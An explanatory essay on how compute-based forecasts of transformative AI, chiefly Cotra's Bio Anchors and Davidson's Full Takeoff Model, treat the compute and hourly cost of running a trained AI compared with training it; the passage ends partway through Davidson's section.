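# Running-cost assumptions in compute-based forecasts of transformative AI

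## Two computing bills: training an AI and running it

Compute-based forecasting estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a milestone by working out when there will be enough computing power to reach it. The milestone is usually transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters often translate this into economic growth roughly ten times faster than before. The best-known forecast of this kind is Bio Anchors, a 2020 draft report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that uses the human brain as a yardstick.

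These forecasts involve two uses of computing power, or "compute". A developer uses it once to train an AI system, and whoever runs the system uses more for every hour of work it does. Cotra asked in which year a project could afford the compute to train a transformative system. But whether a company would choose the AI over a person depends on the compute needed to run it, as does the number of AIs that can work at once. Anyone who forecasts an economic transformation therefore makes an assumption about running compute, even if they don't state it.

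In its summary of Cotra's report, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives three reasons for measuring progress in compute: compute looked like the most likely bottleneck, adding more of it had brought fairly regular improvement, and it comes in standard units, unlike data and ideas. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a lay account of the same report, identifies the weakness of this approach. A developer could buy all the compute and still find no way to give the AI a huge number of tries at the task that matters.

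### What each bill pays for

Training is trial and error on a vast scale. In Karnofsky's example of speech recognition, the model (here always the AI, never the forecast) receives an audio file, makes a guess, gets the right answer and adjusts its internal connections, millions of times over. Each adjustment takes arithmetic operations, each of which is called a FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP a developer uses, once, to create the model.

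Running the model also takes arithmetic, but this is most naturally measured as a rate. Runtime compute, also called inference compute, is the number of operations per second (FLOP/s) needed to run a trained model. FLOP and FLOP/s are easy to confuse, but they differ in the same way as distance and speed.

The numbers are so large that forecasters write them as powers of ten and compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10¹⁵ is a hundred times 10¹³, or two orders of magnitude larger.

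A bigger model takes more computation both to train and to run. Language models of the 2020s read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They use about two FLOP per token for every active parameter, and more when documents are long. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Because the computation for both training and running depends on the model's size, a forecaster can use one to estimate the other. In Bio Anchors, Cotra used the computation needed to run a brain-sized model as a step towards estimating the computation needed to train it.

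Running one copy of an AI takes far less computing power than training it. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* gives tens of thousands of chips as a common figure for training a leading model and a few dozen for running one copy of it. Additional copies need no more training, so a company can justify spending far more on training one AI than anyone could spend on educating one person.

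Employers choosing between an AI and a worker compare the AI's running cost with the worker's wage, not with the training budget. A model that a laboratory can afford to train may therefore still be too expensive to use. A laboratory could spend billions on a model that does an accountant's job perfectly, but if each hour of its work costs $1,000, accountants will keep their jobs. It is just as possible that the AI accountant costs $5 an hour and every firm wants one, but the world's chips can run only enough copies to staff a few cities.

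### Capability, price and quantity

A milestone in one of these forecasts can include up to three conditions: the AI can do the task (capability), it does the task for less than a human would charge (price), and there is enough hardware to run the copies needed to replace the people now doing it (quantity). Two forecasters who agree about the technology can still give different dates because one includes more of these conditions in the definition.

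Published definitions differ on whether there must be enough compute to run AI in the quantity needed to replace human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, asked when machines would be able to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". This covers capability and price but not quantity, since the survey told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. The Full Takeoff Model, a forecast in Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), defines the two cases separately. AI could "readily perform" a task if organisations could profitably make the necessary adjustments within a year, but could "readily automate" it only if there is also enough runtime compute to replace every human doing it.

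Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) give the strictest version in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in a forecasting contest. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do more or less any task a person can.) They treat capability, price and chip supply as separate requirements, and set the price limit at $25 an hour. Their definition of transformative AI excludes an AI that is as intelligent as a human, writes best-selling books and advises governments, but needs outsized amounts of compute.

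This distinction does not matter for every purpose. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders separate dangers that come from a single extraordinary feat, such as designing a weapon, from dangers that come from AI doing ordinary work in bulk. A feat needed only once can be dangerous at almost any price. Price and quantity matter for the bulk work, which is also where faster economic growth would have to come from.

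### Two formulas

The runtime requirement is the computing speed, in FLOP/s, that a forecaster assumes an AI needs to do the work of one human at human speed. Forecasters use it to calculate both the running cost, in dollars per hour of human-equivalent work, and the fleet size, which is the number of human-equivalent AI workers that a given stock of chips can run at once.

Running cost per hour = (runtime requirement ÷ useful FLOP/s per chip) × rental price per chip-hour

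Fleet size = available FLOP/s ÷ runtime requirement

The division inside the first formula gives the number of chips one AI worker occupies.

This example uses invented, round numbers. A chip does 10¹³ useful FLOP/s and rents for $2 an hour. There are a million such chips, which together provide 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The AI model has 100 billion active parameters and uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If it must process 500 tokens a second to keep up with a person, its runtime requirement is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. One AI worker therefore needs ten chips and costs $20 an hour, and the million chips can run 100,000 workers. There are 500,000 people the AI might replace, each earning $40 an hour.

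| Runtime requirement | Chips per worker | Running cost per hour | Fleet size | Against a $40 wage and 500,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 1 | $2 | 1,000,000 | Cheaper, with copies to spare |
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 10 | $20 | 100,000 | Cheaper, but too few copies |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 100 | $200 | 10,000 | Too expensive and too few |

The AI is equally capable in every row. A tenfold increase in the runtime requirement raises the hourly cost tenfold and cuts the fleet to a tenth of its size, which in this example is enough to turn full replacement of the workforce into partial replacement or none.

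The other inputs each affect only one of the two results. Doubling the number of chips doubles the number of AI workers but doesn't by itself change the hourly cost, and halving the rent halves the hourly cost without adding workers. Only the runtime requirement and the useful speed of each chip affect both, so a forecaster who is wrong about the requirement gets both the number of workers and their hourly cost wrong.

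The middle row resembles OpenAI's situation as reported in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*. On the tasks it could do, the AI was typically much cheaper than a person, but the company could run far too few copies to match the world's workforce. Such a shortage also puts upward pressure on the rental price of chips. If 100,000 AI workers at $20 an hour are competing for jobs that pay $40, employers will outbid one another for the chips, and the rent could double to $4 before a human became the cheaper choice. The AI would then have reached price parity, where its running cost equals the wage for the same task, because scarcity had raised its cost from below that wage. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) suggests this could happen in practice. It estimates that the world's capacity to run models was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while rough indicators of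 demand were growing about tenfold. Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain, but holding the rental price fixed while demand grows so quickly is a strong assumption.

The simple arithmetic has two complications. The first is that an AI copy can run around the clock. It then works as many hours as three people on eight-hour shifts, so "100,000 workers" could mean 100,000 running copies or the equivalent of 300,000 employees. In the middle row, even 300,000 would be too few, but a factor of three could easily change the result in a closer case.

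The developer also has to recover the cost of training. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders include a share of it in their $25 an hour, along with the cost of a robot body where the job needs one. Suppose training the hypothetical model cost $1 billion and the developer wants the money back within a year. Spread over 100,000 copies working continuously, that adds a little over $1 to each hour. With only 10,000 copies it adds more than $11, and with a million about 11 cents. A high runtime requirement therefore also raises the training cost per hour, because there are fewer working hours to spread it over.

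### Where the inputs come from

The word "useful" matters in the first formula because chips rarely reach the peak speed their manufacturers advertise. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put Nvidia's H100, a leading chip when they wrote, at about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the best case and an optimistic 10¹⁵ in real use. In its estimate of OpenAI's digital workers, Epoch AI assumed that chips running models achieve between 5% and 30% of peak speed. In that range, using peak speed would understate the hourly cost in the first formula, and overstate the fleet in the second, by a factor of between three and twenty.

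The shortfall is mostly due to memory. A model reads all its input tokens in parallel, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. It writes its output one token at a time, and for each new token the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again. In Epoch AI's 2026 analysis, the arithmetic units are idle for much of the writing stage because the data hasn't arrived. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users together, so that one fetch serves all of them. Adding users lowers the cost per token up to a point, after which it only makes everyone wait longer. Two chips with equal FLOP/s can therefore do very different amounts of work per hour when running a model.

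The runtime requirement is harder to estimate. A forecaster can start from an estimate of how much computation the brain performs, or count the tokens a current model uses on a job and multiply by the computation each token takes. Neither method measures the AI in question, which doesn't exist yet. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the enormous research workforce that one developer's chips could sustain once AI reaches expert level at "runtime costs comparable to those of today's systems". That assumption seems a sensible starting point, but if the first AI to reach expert level does so by thinking ten times as long, the workforce will be a tenth of the size.

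A standard way to get more out of a model is to let it think for longer, for example by having it reason step by step or produce a hundred answers and pick the best. A less heavily trained model can therefore match a better one by using more compute each time it runs, which is known as the training–runtime trade-off. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an example in which two models whose training compute differed tenfold reached the same score on a test of difficult science questions. The less trained model needed 1.6 million tokens, roughly fourteen times the 111,000 or so that the other needed.

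The trade also works in reverse. Developers often train a smaller model for longer than would be efficient if only training compute mattered, because, as Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains, a smaller model uses less compute for every token it processes. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI's researchers treat a tenfold increase in training compute as worth about a tenfold increase in runtime compute, though with wide uncertainty and only over a few orders of magnitude.

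In the invented example, a one-for-one trade means that the developer could cut training compute to a tenth and still have a model that does the job, but running it would cost $200 an hour instead of $20. The developer could meet the capability condition sooner, but the model would fail the price condition. Whether that changes the forecast date depends on which condition the forecaster wrote into the milestone.

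Forecasters rarely count raw FLOP, because better algorithms let the same chips produce a better model. Davidson defines effective compute as physical compute multiplied by software quality relative to a base year. If algorithms have become four times as efficient since then, a training run of 10²⁴ physical FLOP counts as 4 × 10²⁴ effective FLOP. This puts better chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms on a single scale.

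The same accounting can apply to the running bill, since better software can also reduce the physical FLOP/s that a worker needs. But the two may not improve at the same rate. Some methods reduce training compute by increasing the compute needed for each use, as with the hundred answers. A forecaster who counts such a method as a gain in training efficiency but leaves the runtime requirement unchanged omits that increase.

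## Bio Anchors, 2020: brain-sized running compute as a step towards training compute

Bio Anchors explicitly estimates that an AI would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at runtime to do a person's work at a person's speed. Cotra used this number to estimate the size of a training run. Her forecast makes almost no use of the cost of running the finished AI.

Cotra wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know how soon it should prepare for advanced AI. She asked when a project could afford to train a "transformative model", which Epoch AI explains as a single model that would be transformative if many copies of it were running. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives the growth rate Cotra had in mind as 20–30% a year for the world economy.

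Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, describes two kinds of model that could be transformative. One could take over so many kinds of jobs that large parts of the economy would start growing at a pace set by AI workers. The other could do the hardest parts of science and engineering, speeding up research so much that some further technology would transform the economy within a few years.

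A definition that depends on many running copies seems to need a limit on what each copy costs. Cotra sets no such limit in Part 3 of the report, where she derives the training requirement, and Epoch AI mentions none in explaining the definition. Cotra came closest to setting one in a 2021 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, where she said that a "virtual human" that could do what a remote worker does "about as well and about as cheaply and quickly" would be transformative.

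Taken literally, "about as cheaply" means price parity. But Cotra offered the virtual human as an example of something that would be sufficient, and added that a real transformative model might be less capable and have a completely different design. It isn't clear whether "about as cheaply" still applies to that model, how many copies count as "many", or whether the project that trains the model must be able to pay for the chips to run them.

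### What has to be affordable

Cotra's affordability test applies to the training run. For each year she compared the FLOP needed to train a transformative model with the FLOP that a single project could buy. Epoch AI summarises the three trends she used:

- Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit.
- The price of compute halves about every 2.5 years, and levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude.
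- Spending on the largest training run rises quickly until 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Cotra based this cap on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

A rough calculation for 2050 combines these trends. Over thirty years, compute becomes about 4,000 times cheaper. One of Cotra's examples used a 2020 price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which she called optimistic, so a dollar would buy about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP by 2050. Spending that started at $1 billion in 2025 would reach the cap in the 2040s. If the largest economy's GDP were $50 trillion in 2050, the cap would be $500 billion, enough for 2 × 10³² FLOP. Algorithms that doubled in efficiency every three years would make that compute about a thousand times as effective, so the project could do what would have taken 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

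Cotra estimated the required training compute using six hypotheses, or "anchors", each of which ties it to a biological quantity. The middle estimates run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Weighing the anchors together, she estimated a 47% chance that the compute would be affordable before 2050 and a median year of 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

### From the brain to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

The runtime figure starts from an estimate of the brain's computing power by Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways of making the estimate.

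He gave most weight to the "mechanistic method", which estimates the computation needed to imitate the brain's parts closely enough to reproduce what it can do. The brain has somewhere between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal about once a second. If each signal counts as one or a few FLOPs, the total is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. More complicated computation may happen inside neurons, but as Cotra pointed out to Filan, there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses. Each neuron would have to do more than a thousand times as much internal computation as a synapse does for this to dominate the total.

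The other methods served mainly as checks. One estimates the compute needed to imitate a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales that up to the whole brain. Another sets an upper limit on the compute needed, using the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit. Carlsmith only briefly discussed the last method, which is based on how much information moves around the brain.

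Joseph Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, that estimates between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s are plausible, and that there is less than a 10% chance that matching it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He also cautioned readers against relying too heavily on these numbers, since neuroscientists don't agree on the answer.

"Enough" here means enough with the right software, which might be very hard to make. Carlsmith also assumed that memory and communication would keep up with the arithmetic, which in practice they often don't. He therefore cautioned against using his estimate to judge which actual computers could match a person. On arithmetic alone, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was already within reach when he wrote. He put Nvidia's V100 chip at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and $10,000, so ten of them would have nominally matched a brain's speed for around $100,000.

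Cotra told Filan about a tradition from the 1990s, associated with Ray Kurzweil and others, of predicting that human-level AI would arrive when a computer as powerful as the brain became cheap, at perhaps $1,000 or $10,000. These were in effect forecasts of running cost, and they tended to give dates between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought those dates were too early because someone would still have to find a program that makes such a computer intelligent. Training is the search for that program, and Bio Anchors is largely an attempt to estimate the cost of that search, with brain-sized running compute as an input.

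Cotra increased the figure from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. In the interview she compared cameras with eyes, which are smaller, sharper and cheaper to make. According to her report, human-made artefacts tend to use energy one to three orders of magnitude less efficiently than natural ones, and to cost three to five orders of magnitude more to manufacture. But she thought a transformative model might need one order of magnitude less compute because it wouldn't need every ability the brain has. She settled on a net increase of one order of magnitude. This was a judgement about what designers could do in 2020, and she expected their designs to keep improving.

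### The subjective second

Cotra's figure is 10¹⁶ FLOP per *subjective second*, the time a model takes to process as much data as a person can in one second. People read about three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process that many words, however long that is by the clock.

Measuring computation per subjective second separates the amount of computation a task needs from the speed at which the model runs. Epoch AI quotes Cotra's example of a model that runs on a thousand times as many FLOP/s as the brain but also reads three or four thousand words a second. It needs a thousand times the hardware but gets through a thousand hours of reading in an hour, so it uses no more computation per subjective second than the brain does, and an hour of human-equivalent work costs the same as it would at human speed. Cotra needed to allow for faster-than-human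 models because some of her hypotheses involve training on tasks that last for subjective years. A model would have to get through those years at thousands of times human speed for the training run to finish in a reasonable time.

At human speed, a subjective second is an ordinary second, so Cotra's figure is the runtime requirement defined earlier, 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per AI worker. But subjective seconds are based on how fast a model takes in or produces data, which isn't quite the same as how fast it gets work done. If a model writes ten pages of reasoning where an accountant would think for a minute, it may be running at human speed or faster and still need far more subjective seconds to finish a tax return. Cotra's figure would then give the right amount of compute per subjective hour but too little per completed return.

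### From running compute to training compute

Cotra next estimated how many parameters a model running on 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have. She observed that typical neural networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass, meaning each time they process an input. She guessed that a transformative model would need 0.1 to 10 forward passes a second, which is about the rate at which synapses fire. A few passes a second would keep up with human speech if each handled one token, and 4 to 10 would match human reaction times.

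Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, which implies a model with 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra assumed the parameter count was about 30 times lower than the FLOP figure, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

She then used this formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points the model must learn from. In Cotra's worked example, K is about 1,700 and α is about 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs roughly six times as many data points. H is the *effective horizon length*, the number of subjective seconds in each data point, or more precisely, how much experience the model needs before the trainer can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse.

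The horizon is short when feedback comes quickly. A model learning to predict the next word finds out at once whether it was right. A model learning to run a company might have to wait years. Cotra's own example is a model that learns to master unfamiliar video games as quickly as people do. She assumed an hour of play per data point (H = 3,600), a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size (F = 10¹¹), and at least 3 × 10⁹ parameters. The formula then gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost around $200 million at her 2020 price. (Cotra's written-out calculation has 10¹¹ in place of the parameter count, but her answer fits 3 × 10⁹.)

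For a transformative model with a horizon of about nine subjective hours, the same formula gives:

10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP

Cotra's reported median for horizons of this length is 3 × 10³⁴, about seven times lower. She combined full probability distributions for these inputs, so a calculation from single central values only roughly reproduces her result.

The runtime figure enters this calculation twice, once as F and again through the parameter count, so a tenfold change in it changes the training requirement nearly a hundredfold. The horizon length has an even larger effect because Cotra was so unsure of it, considering anything from one subjective second to several subjective years possible. She argued for long horizons on the grounds that a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, and evolution had selected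 for that ability over generations lasting months or years. She also argued that horizons could be shorter if trainers found shortcuts, such as having people judge the model's individual steps before the final result.

### Which anchors use the runtime figure

Cotra split the range of horizons into three anchors and added three more based on other biological quantities. Her weights and median estimates were as follows.

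| Anchor | Weight | Median training FLOP | Use of the 10¹⁶ runtime figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | None |
| Neural network, short horizon (up to 17 minutes) | 20% | 10³¹ | For F and for parameters |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | For F only |
| Neural network, medium horizon (up to 1.7 weeks) | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | For F and for parameters |
| Neural network, long horizon (up to 32 years) | 15% | 10³⁸ | For F and for parameters |
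| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | None |
| None of these is enough | 10% | – | None |

Epoch AI's summary has the short- and long-horizon weights the other way round, at 15% and 20%. The table follows Cotra's report.

Anchors that use the runtime figure get three-quarters of the weight. The genome anchor uses it only once, because Cotra set the number of parameters equal to the 750 million bytes in human DNA. She doubted that researchers could soon build a network with so few parameters for its computing power, but she thought the genome might indicate how much of a model's training had to involve long horizons.

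The lifetime and evolution anchors do not use the size of the finished model. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by a billion seconds, about 32 years, to get 10²⁴ FLOP. She then raised the estimate about a thousandfold because AI systems already needed far more experience than a child. She also reduced the probability of totals so low that a company could already have afforded them, which brought the median to 10²⁸ FLOP. For the evolution anchor, she estimated the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries, assuming that the average animal's nervous system did about as much computation as a nematode worm's.

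These two anchors are compatible with very different running costs. Cotra noted that a project could reach the evolution anchor's total by training an enormous model on a normal amount of data, or a smaller model on much more. The enormous model might need 10¹⁸ FLOP per subjective second, a hundred times her usual figure. Both models would count as equally affordable to train, but an hour's work from the enormous one would cost a hundred times as much as an hour's work from a model of her usual size.

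### The hourly cost Cotra left out

Cotra's numbers imply a price for an hour of human-equivalent work, though she doesn't state one. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, the hour takes 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would have cost $360 in 2020 at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. If the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, the cost falls to about $22 in 2030 and 9 cents in 2050.

These figures are probably too low for the early years. They assume a price that Cotra considered optimistic even for a training run, and chips are usually less efficient at running models than at training them. If a dollar buys only a tenth as much useful arithmetic when running a model, an hour costs $3,600 in 2020, $225 in 2030 and 90 cents in 2050. The calculation leaves out better algorithms, which might also lower these costs.

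A price condition would have made little difference at Cotra's median date, because an AI that costs 9 or 90 cents an hour is cheaper than almost any worker. There would also have been enough chips to run many copies. If the $500 billion project in the earlier example spread its 2 × 10³² FLOP over a year, the same chips could afterwards run about 600 million copies at human speed, assuming equal efficiency. In this forecast, anyone who can afford to train the model by 2050 can also afford to run it, so it is reasonable to ignore the running cost.

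The omission matters most for the early part of the forecast, which covers the short timelines that people now take most seriously. Cotra's model gave a 10% chance that the training compute would be affordable by 2031. An AI trained around then would undercut many office workers if it cost $22 an hour to run, but very few at $225. At the higher price, a forecaster who required price parity would have to wait several more years before counting it.

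### Whether a brain is a fair guide to a machine's running cost

One objection is that AI systems may need much less computation than brains to do the same work, or much more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists among the main criticisms of Bio Anchors that biological quantities may not capture the computation that matters for intelligence. Carlsmith acknowledged that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way, so none of his estimation methods directly indicates the minimum computation required.

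Allyn-Feuer and Sanders object that all of Cotra's estimates derive from one narrow figure for the brain, with a tenfold "fudge factor" on top. They are partly right, since the factor of ten is a judgement call, and Cotra presented it as one. But she used a distribution several orders of magnitude wide, and her evolution anchor doesn't use the human brain at all. Most of her anchors do share a conversion rate of about one FLOP per synaptic signal, which she applied to nematodes as well as people. If that rate is badly wrong, most of the estimates move in the same direction, and averaging over six anchors does little to reduce the error.

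Defenders of the method reply that it was never supposed to give an exact answer. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the weaknesses critics have identified but still finds the method useful. Epoch AI similarly argues that the route Cotra considered, training one giant model, is an unusually brute-force way to build transformative AI, so the date at which it becomes affordable is a "soft upper bound". Transformative AI will arrive sooner if someone finds a cheaper way.

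That seems a good defence of the training date, but it works less well for the running cost. Carlsmith's estimate gives a kind of upper limit, because if 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for a brain, then some program can do a person's work at that speed. But training may not produce that program. A developer in a hurry may well accept a wasteful one, or even choose it through the training–runtime trade-off. The first AI to do a job could therefore cost more per hour than the brain estimate suggests, even if a much cheaper one is possible. Cotra's extra factor of ten allows for some waste, but the argument doesn't show that ten is enough.

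Researchers still use the brain figure because they have nothing better. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), a paper on how many AI minds there could be, adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as its benchmark after explaining why brains and computers are hard to compare. A rough estimate of how much compute is sufficient may be good enough for that purpose. But the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, which is too imprecise for an employer comparing the cost of an AI with a $40 wage.

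### Cotra's revision in 2022

Two years after the report, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the change to faster progress in algorithms and scaling, but the first reason Cotra gave was a lower threshold for what counts as transformative.

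In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially in science. By 2022 she thought that automating most of the work in AI research would probably be enough, because the resulting systems would speed up the development of better ones, which could then automate the rest of science. She argued that a model that has to master only one field could be noticeably smaller and could learn from shorter tasks, since a programmer finds out quickly whether code works.

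A smaller model would also be cheaper to run, so the revision implicitly lowered the runtime requirement. It raised the relevant wage too, although Cotra doesn't seem to have had this in mind. AI researchers are among the best-paid workers in the world, so an AI that costs $200 an hour could be good value for a laboratory but too expensive for a call centre. Under the new definition, a project could therefore reach the milestone at a running cost that would have ruled out general automation.

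### What the forecast got wrong

By 2026, even 2040 looked late to many forecasters. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander asked why the original report had been right about so much yet given a date that no longer seemed plausible. He relied on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who had compared the inputs to Cotra's forecast and to a later model by Davidson with measurements from Epoch AI.

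Cotra was close on spending and the price of compute, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. Her large error was expecting algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the measured rate was about 3 times. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, she forecast that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that is a difference of more than 200-fold.

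Cotra's mistake came from relying mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built. Later work found that the measured rate depends heavily on the difficulty of the task, and that progress is faster at the frontier than on an old, easy benchmark. Cotra had said that she spent less time on her estimate of algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. When Crox put the newer measurements into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030.

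Alexander doesn't include the brain estimate or the runtime figure among the errors. He found that the choice of anchors had mattered surprisingly little. The forecast hardly changes if only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days is used, because the extreme anchors roughly cancel out. This is weak evidence that Cotra's 10¹⁶ wasn't wildly wrong as an input to the training estimate, since a tenfold error would be hard to see next to the much larger one about algorithms. The two errors would also be hard to separate, because better algorithms sometimes let a smaller model, with a lower runtime requirement, do what used to take a larger one.

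This exercise doesn't really test Cotra's figure as an estimate of running compute. Alexander mentions a jump in AI abilities around 2024, when developers began letting models compute for much longer before answering. He sets it aside because Cotra wasn't measuring that kind of change and because it was probably too small to explain the error in her date. That is fair for a forecast of training compute, but longer thinking adds directly to the compute needed to run a model. By the rule of two FLOP per active parameter per token, a model with 100 billion active parameters that writes ten tokens a second uses about 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, one five-thousandth of Cotra's figure. Whether the model really needs that much less compute than she assumed depends on how many tokens it takes to do what a person does in a second.

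## The Full Takeoff Model, 2023: when a task counts as automatable

Cotra never said how many copies of a transformative model would have to run, or how much each could cost. Tom Davidson, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, addressed the number of copies in his Full Takeoff Model. It starts with Cotra's estimates of training compute and calculates the length of "takeoff", the time between AI that can do 20% of the economy's mental work and AI that can do all of it. Across 10,000 simulations with different inputs, the median takeoff lasted about three years, and the median year in which AI could do all of this work was 2043.

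Those results depend on what it means for AI to be able to do a task. Davidson's definition requires that using the AI be profitable, yet the simulation never compares the cost of running an AI with a wage. He thought this comparison was unnecessary because renting computing power equal to a human brain's already cost only about $10 an hour. His own model implies a much higher figure, although by 2043 the difference hardly matters.

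### Performing a task and automating it

The model covers cognitive tasks, meaning any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the brain does. A plumber's cognitive tasks include examining the leak, choosing a plan and deciding what to do from one second to the next, but not turning the spanner. AI can "readily perform" a task if organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. In the full-length *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), Davidson assumes that organisations treat those changes as a priority.

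The one-year limit excludes AI that is useful only in principle. Davidson imagines an AI that can write a presentation, but only from a plan in a particular format. Somebody still has to produce the plan in that format, and fitting the AI into an office may take a lot of reorganisation. He therefore suspects it is hard to automate a small part of a job quickly, and that AI that meets the one-year limit for a fifth of all tasks may not be far from AI that can do the rest.

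AIs can "readily automate" a task only if there are also enough of them to replace everyone who does it. If people write a billion emails a day, the AIs must be able to write more than a billion a day of similar quality. Earlier automation can raise this threshold. If people who no longer write emails become programmers, it takes more AIs to replace all the programmers.

This gives Davidson two endpoints. The first is AGI, a single AI or a collection of narrower systems that can readily perform practically all cognitive tasks, even if only one copy is running. The second, which he calls "100%-AI", can readily automate all of those tasks, so there must be enough compute to replace the world's entire cognitive workforce. If a laboratory trained an AI that could do anything a remote worker can, but the world's chips could run only a million copies, the laboratory would have AGI but not 100%-AI.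 In most of his simulations, the gap between the two is less than a year, because anyone with enough compute to train AGI can also run a huge number of copies.

AI can reach either endpoint before anyone uses it. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), a post explaining the report's main lessons, Davidson stresses that "20%-AI" could automate 20% of tasks but may not be doing so. He expected about three years between 20%-AI and 100%-AI, but about ten years between employers using AI for 20% of tasks and for more than 95%, assuming that the AI does what people want. Regulation, caution and opposition from workers would slow adoption.

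### Counting tasks by what people earn

A statement such as "AI can do 20% of tasks" needs a way of counting tasks, since answering an email and designing a bridge shouldn't count equally. Davidson weights each task by the money people earned while doing it in 2020:

Weight of a task = total pay for time spent on the task ÷ total pay for all tasks

World GDP was about $100 trillion, and roughly half of it went to workers. On this measure, 1% of tasks was worth about $500 billion a year and 20% about $10 trillion. Estimates of AI revenue at the time ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, so Davidson concluded that AI could not yet readily perform even 1% of tasks.

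He fixes the weights at 2020 values because automation changes the economic value of tasks. Most workers once farmed, but farming is now a small share of rich economies, while health care and education have grown. If the weights changed every year, tasks would lose weight as AI took them over, and the percentage would be hard to interpret.

One problem with fixed weights is that people will invent new kinds of work. An AI that can do everything people did in 2020 might not be able to do the jobs of 2040. Davidson accepts that this objection has some force. He partly answers it by treating a new job as a new use for an old task that AI still can't do, which makes that task more valuable. He also admits that nobody could measure the percentage precisely, and suggests that sceptics treat it as an arbitrary scale from the AI of the time to AGI.

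This measure combines the number of hours worked with the pay for each hour, which matters for running costs. Suppose 20 million people do one task for $5 an hour and a million people do another for $100 an hour. Both groups earn $100 million an hour, so the tasks have equal weight. An AI that can do either task for $50 an hour would be half the price of the workers on the better-paid task but ten times the price of those on the other. The percentage of tasks AI can *profitably* do therefore depends on its running cost as well as its abilities, and the weights alone don't show how much difference the running cost makes.

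### A brain for $10 an hour

Davidson acknowledges that his measure ignores the cost at which AI can perform a task. He justifies this with a calculation in *Takeoff speeds report*. An A100, a widely used Nvidia chip, cost about $1 an hour to rent and provided about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's median estimate for the brain, a standard one, is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Ten chips would therefore match a brain for $10 an hour. Since computing keeps getting cheaper, Davidson expected that by the time AI could do a task, it would do it for less than a person would cost.

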